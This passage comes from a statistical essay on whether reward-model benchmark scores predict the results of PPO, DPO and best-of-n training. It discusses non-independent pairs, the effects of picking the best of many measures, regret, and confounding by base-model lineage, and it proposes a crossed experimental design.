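The approximation also assumes that the points have no extreme outliers. For the 17 reward models under PPO, it would give an interval of 0.37 to 0.89, but removing three of them changes the correlation to −0.72, outside that interval. A formula based on $n$ alone can't show this, so a scatter plot is at least as important as the interval.

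### Ninety pairs from ten reward models

Each reward model in Wen and colleagues' study appears in 18 of the 90 gold-proxy pairs, nine times as the gold reward and nine times as the proxy, so the pairs are not independent observations.

The PPO results all come from ten trained policies, so one bad run can distort 18 results. The policy from that run does badly under the other nine gold rewards. When the run's own reward model is the gold reward, the same policy is the standard against which the other nine policies are measured, so they look better than they should.

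The accuracies overlap even more. Accuracy here measures agreement between two reward models, so swapping which one is the gold reward doesn't change it. The 90 pairs therefore have at most 45 different accuracies.

The interval for the PPO correlation of 0.61 is about 0.46 to 0.73 if the pairs count as independent, and −0.03 to 0.90 if the experiment counts as ten observations. The correct width is probably between these, since ten reward models provide more than ten comparisons. One way to estimate it is to leave out one reward model at a time, with all 18 of its pairs, and see how much the correlation changes.

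Wen and colleagues report margins with many of their correlations, such as 0.68 ± 0.04. These margins seem to reflect only the random choice of test answers, since the correlations for RewardBench's fixed answers have none. If so, they don't measure how much the correlations might change with a different set of ten reward models.

### Picking the best of many measures

Frick and colleagues compared many measures with the same nine Arena scores. Their charts cover five measures on five tests with checkable answers and seven measures on seven categories of human votes. That makes 74 correlations before counting averages, and the headline figure is one of the highest.

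Choosing the highest of many correlations exaggerates the strength of the relationship. With nine reward models, the correlation between an unrelated measure and the outcome varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Among 74 such measures, if independent, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.75. PPE's measures overlap heavily, so the real effect is smaller. If they were equivalent to ten independent measures, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.55 by chance.

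The PPE result may still be real. Pairwise accuracy on human votes was an obvious measure to try, and a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models has a p-value of about 0.015 if the measure was the only one tested and was chosen in advance. The figure of 0.80 for accuracy in the worst categories deserves more caution, because it also involved choosing a quantile after seeing the results. The best check would be to fix one measure and test it on new reward models.

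The choice of correlation statistic can also determine whether a paper reports a positive or a negative relationship. *Personalized RewardBench* reports four statistics for each of three sets of test items. For an older set based on Chatbot Arena, the Spearman correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.09, but the weighted Kendall correlation, which gives more weight to the top ranks, is −0.07. For PPO, the two figures are 0.03 and −0.15. All four values come from the same six reward models, and all are too close to zero to mean much.

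A developer may care less about the whole ranking than about the cost of trusting the benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* measures this as regret,

$$100\times\frac{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}},$$

where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest improvement from training with any of the reward models and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the improvement with the one that scores highest on the benchmark. Applied to the PPO results of Malik and colleagues, the formula gives a regret of 94% for all 17 reward models, because the top scorer improved the policy by only 0.4 points out of a possible 6.6. Yet the correlation over the same 17 is 0.72. Among the nine matched reward models, where the correlation is slightly negative, regret is only 14%, and much of that is probably noise.

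### Reward models that differ in several ways at once

Confounding is the likely cause of the correlation of −0.72 under PPO, which neither range restriction nor noise explains. Confounding means that another factor is linked to both the benchmark scores and the results. Here that factor is probably the base model, because the three Llama-based reward models have high benchmark scores but poor PPO results.

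Lineage match might also explain the order of the nine DPO policies, but an exact match did not guarantee a gain. Skywork's 8B, the only reward model that appears from its name to share the policy's Llama 3.1 base, brought none.

A looser version of the idea, that any reward model from the Llama 3 family has an advantage, fits the scores a little better. The three reward models with Llama 3 or 3.1 in their names led to an average Arena score of 1188, compared with 1180 or 1181 for the four from the InternLM, Gemma and Nemotron families. If the two Athene models are also counted as Llama models, the Llama average rises to 1198. But a gap of 17 or 18 points between groups of five and four models could easily be chance, and it depends on including the Athene models, which may be better for other reasons.

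One such reason is the training data. The nine reward models include three pairs from the same developer.

| Developer | Sizes | Arena scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70B and 8B | 1216 and 1209 | 7 |
| Skywork | 27B and 8B | 1173 and 1176 | 3 |
| InternLM | 20B and 7B | 1173 and 1204 | 31 |

The two Skywork models differ in both base family and size, yet their policies did equally well. The average gap within the three same-developer pairs is 14 points, compared with 21 for all possible pairs of the nine models. This fits the idea that a developer's data and training methods matter more than the base model or size, but three pairs are too few to establish it, and the InternLM pair is an exception.

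So lineage match doesn't explain the DPO ranking. This doesn't refute lineage match under PPO, because the two experiments differed in method, policy, reward models and outcome measure.

### A crossed design

Separating these causes requires a crossed design, in which every level of one factor occurs with every level of the others. The simplest case concerns lineage. Let $Y_{TL}$ be the result of training a Llama policy with a Tulu-based reward model, so that the first letter gives the reward model's base and the second gives the policy. The effect of lineage is then

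$$L = (Y_{TT}-Y_{LT})-(Y_{TL}-Y_{LL}).$$

The first bracket shows how much better Tulu-based reward models are for a Tulu policy, and the second shows the same for a Llama policy. Malik and colleagues measured only the first. Their results below use both preference data sets and the same training settings.

| | Tulu policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based reward model | 60.4 | Not tested |
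| Llama-based reward model | 55.2 (average of two) | Not tested |

The first bracket is therefore about 5 points. If Llama-based reward models are simply poor for PPO, the second bracket should also be about 5, so $L$ will be near zero. If lineage matters equally in both directions, the second bracket should be about −5, so $L$ will be near 10.

This test would need few runs. With $n$ runs in each cell and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the standard error of $L$ is $2\sigma/\sqrt n$. With $\sigma=0.76$ and three runs per cell, or 12 in total, the standard error is about 0.9 points, which is small enough to distinguish an $L$ of zero from an $L$ of 10 points. Each run should use a separately trained reward model, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad model.

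A larger version could also separate the effects of training data and model size. Both model families come in 8B and 70B versions, and training each model separately on the Tulu data and the Skywork data would give eight reward model recipes. The Tulu set is more than three times as large as the Skywork set, and Malik and colleagues found that using only part of either set lowered performance. The two sets should therefore be the same size, because a difference between the full sets could reflect quantity as well as content.

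Training three reward models from each of the eight recipes gives 24 in total. Using each one to train both policies by DPO, PPO and GRPO would take 144 runs. The same reward models could also select answers by best-of-16 with little extra compute. Every resulting policy should be evaluated using the same human votes, automatic judge and answer checks, with the prompts and the number of tuning attempts held constant. Repeating some runs with the same reward model would show how much of the noise comes from training the policy and how much from training the reward model.

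*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* combined each of 13 reward models with each of four policies and ran every combination three times, for 156 runs. This is the closest published example of a crossed design with repetition, but it used small policies and only one training method, RLOO. Crossing reward models with policies can show whether the best reward model depends on the policy, but finding out whether base model, data or size is responsible also requires reward models that vary in those one at a time.

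The crossed design would be good for finding causes but poor for measuring a benchmark's predictive validity, because 24 reward models from eight recipes provide far fewer than 24 independent observations. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.2 takes around 55 independent reward models. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and used 17 of them for PPO, so the main obstacle is training the policies.
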